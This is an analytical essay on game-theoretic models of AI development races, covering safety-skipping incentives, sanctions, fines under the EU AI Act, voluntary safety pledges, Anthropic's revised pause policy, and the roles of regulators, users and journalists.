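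The race changes from one game to the other at p_r = 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 here. Mutual inspection or a credible promise could therefore be enough when p_r is between 0.67 and 0.78, but between 0.33 and 0.67 a regulator would have to change the payoffs. A regulator who knew only that the race was in the dilemma zone would not know which remedy to use.

Compliance is also not guaranteed in the compliance zone. At p_r = 0.9, universal unsafety is still an equilibrium, because a developer who turns safe alone gets 0 instead of 7.5. Imitation favours safety there because safety becomes the better choice when only about 18% of developers are safe. An industry that started out unsafe could still take some time to reach that share.

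### How much the speed advantage matters

Han and colleagues conclude that controlling developers' speed appears essential in a short race. Their formulas give these boundaries for different speed advantages:

| Speed advantage s | Innovation zone ends | Prisoner's dilemma ends | Dilemma zone ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
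| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The dilemma zone is widest when safety work takes almost no time. If unsafe developers are 10% faster, the zone covers more than half of all possible risk levels. The group gains very little from such a small speed advantage, but finishing slightly sooner is enough for an unsafe developer to take the whole prize. Tools that make safety work faster would therefore not end the dilemma unless they removed the speed advantage completely.

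The innovation zone depends on averaging payoffs over rounds. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones but receive it earlier. If developers cared about the total instead, universal safety would be better at any positive risk, and the innovation zone would disappear. Averaging makes a prize won in two-thirds of the time worth 50% more, which makes sense if a developer can immediately start another race of equal value, but less sense if the race happens only once. A regulator using the model to argue against a safety rule would first have to show that the time saved is worth that much.

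### Why copying the rival fails in a short race

The copying strategy has no effect on the thresholds in a short race, even though it was meant to let developers respond to recklessness with recklessness. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that this is contrary to the usual models of repeated social dilemmas, where reciprocity helps.

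The copier loses because it is safe in the first round. When its unsafe rival completes step 100, the copier has completed 99.5 steps and gets none of the prize, even though it skipped safety work in every round but one. Threatening to copy an unsafe rival does not deter that rival, because it is already ahead when the copier carries out the threat.

This failure depends on treating a lead of half a step as decisive. Suppose instead that developers who finish this close together split the prize, and that the copier bears the same setback risk as its rival. At p_r = 0.6, a copier and an unsafe developer racing each other would then earn 30 each, while two copiers would still earn 50 each. An unsafe developer would earn 30 against either type, so it could never do better than a copier. The same is true everywhere above the collective threshold, so the dilemma zone would disappear in a population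 of copiers and unsafe developers.

### More developers and shared disasters

Adding developers to a short race does not change the collective threshold, because all of them would share the prize equally whether they were all safe or all unsafe. It does raise the imitation threshold. In a group of N, a safe developer receives part of the prize only if everyone else is safe too, and a single unsafe developer is enough to take it away. The imitation threshold becomes

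1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N.

At s = 1.5, the boundary between the dilemma and compliance zones rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.94 with five and 0.98 with ten, so the dilemma zone takes over almost all of the compliance zone. Extra competitors usually made the one-shot race more dangerous too, by narrowing the leader's lead. Here all developers are equally able, and extra competitors matter because any one of them can beat the rest by skipping safety precautions.

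These results assume that every developer can meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) keeps the same race but puts the developers on networks.

Han and colleagues also test the case where a disaster harms the safe rival. The unsafe developer still loses everything, and its safe rival loses a fraction γ of its earnings, from none (γ = 0) to all (γ = 1). In a short race, the thresholds are the same at every γ, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one would not win the prize anyway and so has almost nothing to lose.

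The claim that shared risk makes no difference in a short race depends on the kind of sharing that Han and colleagues chose. In their test, two unsafe developers face the same probability of disaster as one. If instead each could cause a separate disaster, and either disaster ruined both, they would keep their winnings only with probability (1 − p_r)², and the innovation zone at s = 1.5 would end at p_r = 0.18 instead of 0.33.

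### The long race

If W is 1,000,000, a prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers care about the revenue of 4 per round instead. Two safe developers earn b/2 − c = 1 each per round. If nobody is checking, two unsafe developers earn 2 each before accounting for the risk of a setback, and 2 × (1 − p_r) after. Universal safety is therefore better when p_r is above 0.5. Speed doesn't affect this comparison, because two equally fast developers each get half the market.

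Copying works much better here. An unsafe developer gains market share from a copier for only one round, because the copier is then unsafe too, and an advantage in one round out of a million makes practically no difference.

Detection also becomes important. In the short race, certain detection would cost a lone unsafe developer only 2.4 per round, compared with about 150 per round from the prize. In the long race, those 2.4 are nearly all it earns. The next table uses the formulas of Han and colleagues to show the level of p_r above which each statement is true:

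| Detection probability p_fo | All safe pays better than all unsafe | Always safe is risk dominant over always unsafe | Copying is risk dominant over always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |

Without detection, copiers resist unsafe development much better than developers who are always safe. With enough detection, developers who are always safe do better, because they get the whole market whenever a rival's unsafe work is detected. If a detected developer also lost its revenue for a large part of the remaining race, the effect would be the same as detecting every unsafe round. This longer penalty would still change nothing in a short race, because it doesn't affect the prize.

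The long race also has a dilemma zone, but the problem is reversed. At p_r = 0.4 without detection, two unsafe developers earn 1.2 each and two safe ones earn 1 each, yet the copying strategy spreads and keeps everyone acting safely. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should promote risk-taking in this zone and that less monitoring would raise welfare.

Without detection, that conclusion rests on a questionable payoff. A copier facing an unsafe rival skips safety in every round but the first, so under the model's own rule it should face nearly a 40% chance of losing everything. The payoff formula omits this risk and gives the copier 2 per round instead of 1.2. With the risk included, unsafe development is risk dominant at p_r = 0.4, and copying becomes risk dominant exactly where universal safety starts to yield a higher payoff, so nobody would need to encourage risk-taking. The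 2020 follow-up attributes the setback to safety work that the winner omitted, which would exempt a copier who finishes just behind. But winning hardly matters in a long race, so it is unclear why the loser should avoid setbacks.

The argument for less monitoring is stronger where detection is already common. At p_fo = 0.4, developers who are always safe prevail once p_r reaches 0.18, although the group would earn more from unsafe development until p_r reaches 0.40. This result doesn't depend on copiers, but it does depend on counting only developers' earnings and leaving out the people whom monitoring protects.

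This reversed dilemma zone grows with the number of developers. Han and colleagues raise b to 6 for larger groups. Without detection, the collective threshold then rises from 0.33 with two developers to 0.83 with five. The market stays the same size while each extra safe developer pays another 1 for safety work, so five safe developers spend 5 of the 6 they earn together. The rise would be smaller if new entrants enlarged the market or developers could share the cost of safety research.

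Sharing the risk of disaster makes developers less safe in a long race. Without detection, the level of p_r needed for copying to be risk dominant rises from 0.25 to 0.50 as γ goes from 0 to 1. The unsafe developer loses as much as before, but its more careful rival now suffers too, so caution becomes less attractive. Han and colleagues regard this as an improvement because it allows more innovation that benefits the group, though a regulator concerned about accidents might reasonably consider it worse.

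### Harm to people outside the race

All three zones depend on a measure of welfare that includes only the developers. Han, Pereira and colleagues defend their focus on private risk by claiming, as the 2026 paper on social physics does, that AI risks fall mainly on developers and users. But users are not players in this race, and no one's payoff includes their losses. The shared-risk test also leaves users out, because it extends the harm only to other developers in the race.

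Counting harm to outsiders would shrink the innovation zone. Suppose each setback harms outsiders by an amount X, measured per round in the same units as the payoffs in the short race. Universal unsafety is then worth 75 × (1 − p_r) − X × p_r per developer, while universal safety is worth 50. Universal unsafety is better only if p_r is below 25/(75 + X). When X is 0, this gives the original threshold of 0.33. If outsiders lose as much as the developer does (X = 75), the innovation zone ends at 0.17, and if they lose ten times as much, it ends at 0.03.

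The imitation threshold stays at 0.78, because developers don't bear these losses. The range of setback probabilities in which they skip safety against the general interest would therefore grow from 0.33–0.78 to 0.03–0.78. Over-regulation would be a danger only for technologies with a very small chance of a setback.

Benefits to outsiders would have the opposite effect. If patients get a useful medical system sooner because its developers hurried, the innovation zone should be larger than the developers' payoffs imply. The objection therefore means that nobody can use the 0.33 boundary to decide whether a safety rule is excessive without first estimating the effects on outsiders, though it doesn't prove that the model is always biased towards laxity.

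### When the winner does not take everything

The short race also assumes a single prize, with nothing for the runner-up. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* describes hundreds of separate AI races, with some developers working on digital marketing and others on military hardware. These races might have different kinds of prizes.

Han and colleagues reply that their model describes races in which the winner gains a large advantage over the others, including some patent and pharmaceutical races, and that the long race covers cases where the prize matters little. The journal version of *To regulate or not* also cites the Thomas theorem, according to which believing in a race can produce the consequences of one, even if the race wasn't real at first. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han,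 Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds that a vaccine developer must show evidence of safety before it can profit, while the winner of an AI race can usually deploy its system and collect the prize without such evidence.

These replies defend a large prize but not the assumption that the runner-up gets nothing, and the dilemma zone is sensitive to that assumption. Suppose the runner-up receives a fixed share of the prize when the winner finishes, and keeps it even if the winner has a setback. At s = 1.5, a share of 10% lowers the imitation threshold from 0.78 to 0.69, and a share of 20% lowers it to 0.59. At 40%, the threshold falls to 0.33 and the dilemma zone disappears. To apply the model to a real market, one would need to know how much second place is worth there.

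The model also assumes that a setback destroys the prize for everyone. At p_r = 0.6, a lone unsafe developer fails 60% of the time, and its safe rival then gets nothing. If the rival could collect the prize in those cases, it would earn 60 per round. Two unsafe developers would earn 48 each, since one of them might survive alone and take the whole prize. Safety would then be the better response to an unsafe rival, and the race would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. The original assumption fits a setback that discredits the whole technology, but not a product failure that sends customers to a more careful competitor.

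The importance of second place also affects the case for a windfall clause. Such a clause made the one-shot race safer by making defeat less bad for the loser. In this race, however, neither threshold depends on the prize, B. If the winner gave half its prize to charity, every payoff in the short race would halve and the three zones would stay the same. To change developers' behaviour, the money would have to go to the runner-up, or the pledge would have to be so large that ordinary revenue mattered more than the prize.

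## Fines, rewards and voluntary commitments

Neither detection nor copying an unsafe rival deterred unsafe development in the short race. Han and colleagues therefore add sanctions and rewards in their paper on incentives that change how fast developers move, because speed decides who gets the prize.

### Slowing an unsafe rival

The sanctions in this model come from other developers, not from a regulator. A punisher always does its own safety work. If its rival skipped safety in the previous round, the punisher cuts the rival's speed by s_β and gives up s_α of its own speed to do so. In practice this might mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to share knowledge with a company that ignores safety standards. (The paper notes that companies can also slow their rivals for worse reasons, for example with cyber-attacks.)

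Take the short race from the previous section, with B/W = 100 and s = 1.5, and suppose that the sanction costs each side 1 unit of speed. The punisher stops completely and the unsafe developer drops from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. The unsafe developer still wins, but it needs 198 rounds instead of 67. Its average payoff, before allowing for setbacks, falls from 150 per round to about 50. If r is the number of rounds that the slowed race takes, punishing is risk dominant over unsafe development when

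p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

Here that threshold is 0.60, down from 0.78 without sanctions. Stronger sanctions make the race longer and lower the threshold further. If the sanction takes 1.5 units from both sides, nobody finishes, and the threshold falls to 0.33, so punishing is favoured throughout the dilemma zone.

Surprisingly, this punishment works even when the punisher loses as much speed as its target. In standard models of cooperation, punishment helps only if it harms the punisher much less than the target. But a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has little left to sacrifice. With the usual values for revenue and safety costs, stopping completely lowers the safe developer's payoff from 0.6 per round to −1.

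The result also depends on averaging payoffs over rounds, as the innovation zone did. If developers cared about their total payoff, the unsafe developer would still collect the whole prize of 10,000, only later. A sanction that slowed both sides by the same amount would then achieve nothing unless it stopped the race.

Efficient sanctions, which slow the rival much more than the punisher, cause the opposite problem. Suppose the punisher gives up only 0.3 of its own speed to cut its rival's by 1. It moves at 0.7 against the rival's 0.5, finishes first after about 142 rounds, and takes the whole prize. This earns it 70 per round, more than the 50 it would earn by sharing the prize with another safe developer. Punishers can then displace unsafe developers at any level of risk. At p_r = 0.2, this is over-regulation, because two unsafe developers would earn 60 each and two safe ones earn only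 50. In the simulations, efficient sanctions make unsafe development less common in the innovation zone.

Sanctions don't eliminate unsafe development in the dilemma zone either. When every developer is safe, punishers have nobody to punish and earn the same as safe developers that never punish, so these non-punishers can spread by chance. Unsafe developers then replace the non-punishers, and punishers may in turn replace the unsafe developers. Stronger sanctions change how long the population spends at each stage of this cycle.

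### Helping a safe rival

A rewarder also does its safety work in every round. It adds s_β to the speed of a safe rival, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, and gives up s_α of its own speed. Two rewarders help each other, so each moves at 1 + s_β − s_α. Rewarding is risk dominant over unsafe development when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

This condition is hard to meet. At p_r = 0.6, the help must add over 0.8 more to the recipient's speed than it takes from the giver's. Two rewarders would then move at more than 1.8 steps per round, faster than unsafe developers. The sanction that slowed both sides by 1 unit reached almost the same threshold without making anybody faster. To cover the whole dilemma zone, the net gain would have to be 2, and safe developers who helped each other would move twice as fast as unsafe ones.

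Rewarders are also easy to exploit. A safe developer that accepts help and gives none back pulls ahead and wins the prize alone, so rewarders never become common. But they can still displace unsafe developers before these free riders displace the rewarders.

Because of this weakness, rewards do not cause over-regulation. In the innovation zone, free riders replace the rewarders, unsafe developers replace the free riders, and the group ends up with the fast development that gives it the highest payoff. When the model includes both punishers and rewarders, the punishers accept help without returning it, and the outcome is much the same as with punishment alone.

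Han and colleagues find that sanctions usually reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone at least as well as rewards. Rewards work better when they take a lot from the giver but give the recipient far more. The researchers recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. In giving this advice, they treat needless caution as the main danger of acting under uncertainty. A regulator who expects outsiders to bear much of the harm could reasonably prefer sanctions even before the risk is clear.

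The rewards have some real counterparts. Han and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on social physics, mention shared safety benchmarks, shared evaluation platforms and joint red-teaming, in which developers attack their own systems to find weaknesses. They leave open how these arrangements would affect firms' incentives to invest in risky capabilities. The reward model can't settle this, because in it only developers that are acting safely receive help, whereas a real firm could use the time it saved on testing to build something more dangerous.

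### How large a fine should be

Governments are more likely to fine a developer than to reduce its speed. The following arithmetic adds a fine to the simplified short race, and it is not a result from the incentives paper. Suppose every unsafe developer pays a fine f per round with certainty, whether or not it has a setback. Safe development is risk dominant when

50 + 0 > [150 × (1 − p_r) − f] + [75 × (1 − p_r) − f], which simplifies to f > 112.5 × (1 − p_r) − 25.

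At p_r = 0.6, the fine has to exceed 20. Just above that level, the race is a coordination game, so it is still an equilibrium for all developers to be unsafe. Once the fine exceeds 30, a developer does better by being safe, whatever its rival does.

The next table shows what different fines do at other levels of risk.

| Fine per round | Safety is risk dominant when p_r is above | Range where the developers' choice is still the worse one for the group |
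|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.78 (too little safety) |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.33 to 0.60 (too little safety) |
| 50 | 0.33 | None |
| 75 | 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.33 (over-regulation) |
| 87.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.33 (over-regulation) |

A fine of 50 makes safety risk dominant exactly where universal safety is better for the developers. It also removes the coordination problem, because above p_r = 0.33 a developer does better by being safe whatever its rival does, and below 0.33 it does better by being unsafe. This works because the fine equals what a safe developer loses when its rival turns unsafe and takes the prize, so the unsafe developer pays for that loss.

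The right fine is B/(2W) for any speed advantage, so the regulator would need to know how much the prize is worth per round, but not how risky or how fast unsafe development is. In the paper on voluntary commitments, Han and colleagues argue that a regulator who wants to punish only harmful risk-taking must know the risk and the speed beforehand. Their argument holds for sanctions that change who wins the race, but in this simplified race, a fine of the right size leaves the decision to the developers, who may know more about the risk. Punishing every unsafe developer therefore does not always cause over-regulation, which comes from the size and form of the sanction.

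Even a fine of 50 has a drawback where risk is low. At p_r = 0.2, both developers remain unsafe, as they should, but each keeps only 10 of the 60 it earns. This loss has no effect in the model, which holds the number of developers fixed. In a real industry, some firms might leave or never enter unless the government returned the money in a way that didn't depend on their safety choices.

The fine must be larger if a setback bankrupts a developer, because the regulator can then collect only from developers that avoided one. At p_r = 0.6, an unsafe developer has only a 40% chance of being able to pay, so the fine has to exceed 50 instead of 20. The fine that matches the collective threshold of 0.33 rises from 50 to 75.

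The regulator also has to find out who is unsafe. If it does so with probability d, a fine of f has to rise to f/d to have the same average effect. At p_r = 0.6, a fine of 20 rises to 40 if the regulator catches half of unsafe developers and to 200 if it catches a tenth. A lone unsafe winner earns 150 per round, so it could not pay a fine of 200 out of the prize.

Mistakes about d can cause over-regulation. Suppose a regulator aims for an average fine of 50, thinks it catches one unsafe developer in four, and sets the fine at 200. If it actually catches half of them, the average fine is 100, which suppresses unsafe development at every level of risk. (Who does the detecting, and whether they have good reason to look, is a separate problem.)

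All these figures include only the developers' payoffs. If outsiders lose as much from a setback as the developer does, universal safety becomes better above p_r = 0.17, and a fine of about 69 makes safe development risk-dominant from that point. Some fines that seem excessive when judged by developers' payoffs alone would then be too low.

### When the European ceiling binds

The European Union's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €10 million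 a fine of up to €15 million.

If skipping safety work gains a provider an amount G, and the Commission finds out with probability d, the fine needed to deter it is G/d. For a large provider, that exceeds the legal ceiling when G is more than 3% of annual turnover multiplied by d. If the Commission were certain to find out, the largest possible fine would cancel a gain of up to 3% of turnover, or about 11 days of sales; if the Commission found out a quarter of the time, it would cancel a gain of less than three days of sales.

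A fine of 3% of turnover could be enough to make a firm complete its documentation or hand over information on time, but it is unlikely to be enough when skipping safety work decides who wins a market. In the short race, even if the whole prize counted as turnover, a lone unsafe winner would be fined 4.5 per round, while the required fine at p_r = 0.6 is 20.

Because the limit on fines is based on the preceding year's turnover, fines are a weaker deterrent for fast-growing companies. If a provider's turnover has tripled since then, 3% of the old figure is 1% of the new one. Fines deter a start-up with small sales and a good chance of a very large prize even less, because its limit may be €15 million however much it stands to win.

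The rule also differs from the fine in the arithmetic because the European Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. It must also keep the fine proportionate, so the actual fine may be well below the ceiling. The same article requires fines to be dissuasive, which may be impossible when the gain is large and detection is unlikely.

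The EU should not necessarily raise the percentage, because a ceiling also protects firms from a regulator that misjudges the harm or its own chance of detecting it. But if a government keeps the ceiling where it is and the gains from racing are large, it would have to rely on better detection or on sanctions other than fines.

### Punishing only broken promises

Han and colleagues propose a different way to avoid over-regulation. Before the race, each developer can sign a pledge to be safe in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both developers sign, and only a signatory that breaks it faces punishment. The model has five strategies:

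- An honest signatory is safe if its rival also signs and unsafe otherwise. It never punishes.
- A punishing signatory behaves in the same way but also slows down a rival that breaks the pledge.
- A false signatory signs and is always unsafe.
- An open risk-taker refuses to sign and is always unsafe.
- A safe non-signatory refuses to sign but is always safe.

In one version of the model, the punishing signatories enforce the pledge and lose some speed by doing so. In the other, an outside institution slows down the offender, and there are no punishing signatories. The paper's examples of such an institution are the European Union and the United Nations.

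Replacing the speed sanction with a certain fine f makes it easier to see how the pledge works. These are one developer's payoffs per round in the simplified short race at p_r = 0.6, ignoring any cost of signing:

| Own strategy | Against an honest signatory | Against a false signatory | Against an open risk-taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest signatory | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| False signatory | 60 − f | 30 − f | 30 |
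| Open risk-taker | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An open risk-taker cannot exploit an honest signatory, because the signatory also races when the other developer has not signed. Two honest signatories earn 50 each, while two open risk-takers earn 30 each, so signing spreads. At p_r = 0.2, two open risk-takers would earn 60 each, still against 50 for signatories, so refusing to sign would spread instead. The switch happens at p_r = 0.33, where 75 × (1 − p_r) equals 50. This is the same as the collective threshold. The size of the fine does not affect this threshold, because neither type ever pays one.

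The honest signatory resembles the developer in the previous section that copied its rival, but it doesn't have to lose a round before responding. It learns the rival's intentions from the pledge before the race starts, so it never falls behind a rival that takes risks openly.

Honest signatories must therefore be willing to race. If they acted safely towards everybody, an open risk-taker would take the whole prize without paying a fine, and the threshold for safety would return to 0.78. The paper reports similar safety outcomes for a variant in which players act safely even without an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with these payoffs.

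Punishment stops false signatories. Without it, a false signatory earns 60 against an honest one, which earns nothing. At p_r = 0.6, the fine must exceed 20 for honest signing to be risk dominant over false signing, the same threshold as for a fine on every unsafe developer. A fine of 200 on every unsafe developer would stop useful risk-taking, but under the pledge it does no harm, because a developer that wants to take risks can refuse to sign. The regulator can therefore set the penalty high enough to make up for poor detection, as long as the offender can pay.

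The simulations match most of this. Open risk-takers dominate when risk is low, signatories who punish dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe non-signatories dominate when risk is higher still. At p_r = 0.6, the pledge results in less unsafe development than sanctions on everybody for most combinations of the sanction's cost and effect. Some false signatories survive when punishment is inefficient, and Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a firm's public reputation could be an additional penalty.

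The strength of an institution's sanction also matters. Without a pledge, a sanction that cuts speed by 1 reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone but over-regulates in the innovation zone. A cut of 0.5 over-regulates less but also reduces unsafe development less in the dilemma zone. Under the model's rules, an unsafe developer slowed by this smaller cut from 1.5 to 1 keeps the half-step lead from its first round and still beats a safe rival.

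The pledge has two weaknesses that these results don't show. First, developers decide whether to sign based on their own payoffs. Suppose p_r is 0.2 and outsiders lose as much from a setback as the developer does. Universal safety is then better overall, but the developers refuse to sign because racing earns them 60 instead of 50. Letting developers refuse prevents over-regulation only when they bear the risks themselves. When outsiders bear much of the harm, a compulsory rule can require safety that no developer would volunteer for.

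The second is disagreement about the risk. The model has two developers who face the same risk, and the paper leaves pledges among larger groups to later work. If a pledge among five developers needed every signature, a developer that believed p_r was 0.2 would refuse to sign, and all five would race even if the true value were 0.6. If the pledge took effect without that developer, the other four would have to be safe while competing with an unsafe rival.

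European law combines parts of both approaches. When setting a fine, the European Commission must take into account any commitments the provider has made in a code of practice. But a provider that has signed nothing can still be fined for breaking the AI Act, so it lacks the freedom that an open risk-taker has in the model.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had promised in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

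The old promise did not depend on what rivals did. In the model, a developer that keeps such a promise against an unsafe rival earns nothing, while at p_r = 0.6 it would earn 30 by racing. A lone signatory in the model therefore has good reason to abandon its pledge. Anthropic also announced the change, which a false signatory would not do.

The new condition in Anthropic's policy depends on how far ahead the company is, whereas an honest signatory's behavior in the commitment model depends on whether its rival has also made a promise. The policy is closer to *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader's safety is Δ/e and falls as its lead shrinks. A policy of this kind protects least when the race is closest, and it gives rivals no reason to hold back in return. A promise to pause if the main competitors did the same would be closer to what the commitment model recommends.

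The case also exposes a gap in the model, which assumes that nobody can withdraw a pledge once the race has started. Anthropic could rewrite its promise because it was part of the company's own policy. If signatories can leave whenever they like, a fine for breaking the pledge does little to deter them, because a developer can benefit from its rival's caution, withdraw, and then skip its own safety work without being fined.

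A fine for leaving would close that gap, but a long enough notice period might too. At p_r = 0.6, a developer that withdraws without warning can earn 60 against a rival that is still being safe. If the rival has time to respond before the withdrawing developer gains a lead, both race and earn 30 each, less than the 50 each earned under the pledge. The notice period would have to be longer than the time a developer needs to gain a decisive lead, and in the short race half a step is enough.

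## Regulators, users and journalists as players

The fines in the previous section worked only if a regulator went looking for unsafe developers. Looking costs money, and a regulator may lose nothing by not doing it. The problem is clearest when a government delegates enforcement to private firms, which have to consider their profits. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) therefore model regulators as agents with their own interests, alongside developers and the users who decide whether to adopt the developers' systems. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) uses the same three parties to study false information produced by AI.

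### How enforcement, safety and trust fail together

Each game has one user, one developer and one regulator. The user adopts the system or refuses it, the developer does the safety work or skips it, and the regulator enforces the rules or doesn't.

The table below uses the paper's standard numbers. If the user adopts a safe system, the user gains 4, the developer earns 4 in sales and the regulator receives 4 in funding. The regulator's funding depends on adoption, as it would if it came from a tax on AI sales. Safety work and enforcement cost 0.5 each. An enforcing regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5 and spends another 0.5 to do so. An unsafe system is worth ε times as much to the user as a safe one, so with ε at −0.5, a user who adopts one loses 2.

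| User | Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Adopts | Safe | Does not | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Adopts | Unsafe | Enforces | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Adopts | Unsafe | Does not | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Refuses | Either | Either | 0 | −0.5 if safe, otherwise 0 | −0.5 if enforcing, otherwise 0 |

The regulator's payoff is always higher if it doesn't enforce, by 0.5 if the developer is safe and by 1 if a user has adopted an unsafe system. Without enforcement, the developer gains 0.5 by skipping safety work, and the user, who now expects to lose 2 from adopting the system, refuses it. All three end up with payoffs of 0, although they could have had 4, 3.5 and 3.5.

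A larger fine would change nothing, because no regulator would impose it. If ε were positive, even an unsafe system would be better for users than none, so they would adopt it anyway and developers would have no reason to make it safer.

### Paying regulators for what they catch

The first remedy is a government reward for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches. Let x be the share of users who adopt and y the share of developers who are safe. With a reward of R, a regulator gains from enforcing when

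x(1 − y)(R − 0.5) > 0.5.

If R is 2 and every user adopts, regulators gain from enforcement as long as more than a third of developers are unsafe. They stop gaining when nearly all developers are safe, because there is almost nobody left to catch. Regulators then enforce less, developers start skipping safety work, and enforcement becomes worthwhile again. Alalawi and colleagues found this cycle in their simulations, with users trusting the system throughout.

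Their equations imply that, averaged over a cycle, a third of developers are unsafe and a third of regulators enforce. Doubling the fine to 3 would halve the average share of regulators who enforce, but a third of developers would still be unsafe. The larger fine makes developers more cautious, so regulators have fewer offences to catch and enforce less. To make more developers safe, the government would have to raise the reward or make enforcement cheaper. A reward of 5.5 would reduce the unsafe share to a tenth. The same difficulty could arise with private auditors paid by results, since an auditor who deters every offence would have none to report.

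The reward also fails if unsafe systems are too harmful. Users gain from adopting only if the share of safe developers is above −ε/(1 − ε), which is a third at ε = −0.5 and a half at ε = −1. In simulations where half of each group started out cooperating, trust survived at ε = −0.5 but collapsed at ε = −1. When only a tenth of each group did, trust collapsed at ε = −0.5 too.

The limit is stricter still in finite populations. With 100 agents in each group, trust never became established when ε was negative. It did when ε was positive, and large rewards then led to a mixture of safe and unsafe development. But when ε is positive, users would adopt the system even without regulation.

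### Users who check the regulator first

In the second remedy, users adopt a system only if its regulator enforces the rules, so a regulator that stops enforcing them loses its funding.

With the numbers above, a regulator in a fully cooperative population earns 3.5 by enforcing and 0 by stopping. A developer earns 3.5 by being safe and 2.5 by being unsafe, and a user earns 4 by adopting and 0 by refusing. Nobody gains by switching alone, provided that two conditions hold:

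- The fine must be larger than the cost of safety work (here 1.5 against 0.5).
- The regulator's funding must be larger than the cost of enforcement (here 4 against 0.5).

Neither condition depends on how harmful an unsafe system is or on government rewards. In the simulations with low enforcement costs, conditional trust led to adoption, safety and enforcement whatever the reward and for both positive and negative ε.

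Conditional trust can also emerge when all users refuse and no regulator enforces. Conditional users then earn 0, the same as users who always refuse, so they can spread by chance. If no developer is safe and the government pays no reward, enforcement becomes profitable once more than a seventh of users are conditional.

Raising the cost of enforcement from 0.5 to 5 means the second condition no longer holds. Even if every user adopts and every developer is safe, a regulator then earns −1 by enforcing and 0 by doing nothing. In the simulations, trust did not develop when unsafe systems were harmful. When unsafe systems were slightly useful, conditional trust reduced adoption because users refused systems that would have benefited them.

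Enforcement could well be expensive for the most advanced AI. Alalawi and colleagues note that evaluators need computing hardware and specialist staff, and compete with AI developers for both. They recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess AI systems and subsidise promising evaluators.

The first condition may also be harder to meet than it is in this model, because the model's developers do not race one another. In the short race, where a developer could win the whole prize by skipping safety, the fine had to be many times the cost of safety work. In their 2026 paper on social physics, Han and colleagues list as an open question when users' trust slows a risky race and when it speeds one up.

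### Can ordinary users judge a regulator?

Conditional trust requires users to know which regulators do their job. Alalawi and colleagues assume that regulators' reputations are public and accurate, but chatbot users may not know who tested the product or how thoroughly.

Adding mistakes to the model shows how accurate users need to be. Suppose users judge a regulator correctly with probability q, and that all developers are safe. A regulator that enforces earns 4q − 0.5 on average, and one that doesn't earns 4(1 − q) from users who misjudge it. Enforcement pays when q is above 0.56. More generally, q has to exceed

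(1 + cost of enforcement / funding) / 2.

At an enforcement cost of 2, users must be right 75% of the time, and at 3.5 they must be right 94% of the time. If the enforcement cost is low, users only need to do a little better than chance, so they don't need to be experts. A regulator's public record might be enough to get them there.

Deliberate deception is a more serious problem than honest mistakes. If a regulator could build an equally good reputation for 0.2 with a publicity campaign, it would have no reason to spend 0.5 on enforcement. Users would then need evidence that is hard to fake. Alalawi and colleagues suggest a register of AI models, so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system. They also suggest that regulators publish their planned tests and later explain any changes. Large companies that provide AI to many people could use this information more easily than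 individuals. None of this shows that ordinary users would pay attention, and the paper leaves testing its predictions to later research.

### When reporting can replace regulation

Users could also rely on somebody else to investigate. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth group of journalists and other commentators. A commentator can pay to investigate and always give correct advice, or guess and be wrong with a fixed probability. Correct advice improves the commentator's reputation and wrong advice damages it. If all users follow the advice, investigating pays when

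cost of investigation < probability that a guess is wrong × (reputation gained + reputation lost).

In one of the paper's cases, a guess is wrong half the time and the gain and loss are 1 each, so an investigation is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1. If it costs 5, the gain and loss must add up to more than 10.

Commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. If they investigate developers, nobody uses an unsafe system, so its developer earns 0 instead of the 3.5 it would earn by being safe. This penalty is harsher than the fine of 1.5, which left an unsafe developer with 2.5. Developers therefore choose safety even without enforcement, which saves regulators money. Reporting can replace regulation if investigations are cheap enough and safety work costs less than the developer earns from sales.

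Reporting on regulators cannot replace them. Users can learn from it which regulators to trust, but the fine must still exceed the cost of safety work, the regulator's funding must exceed the cost of enforcement, and investigations must stay within the same cost limit as before.

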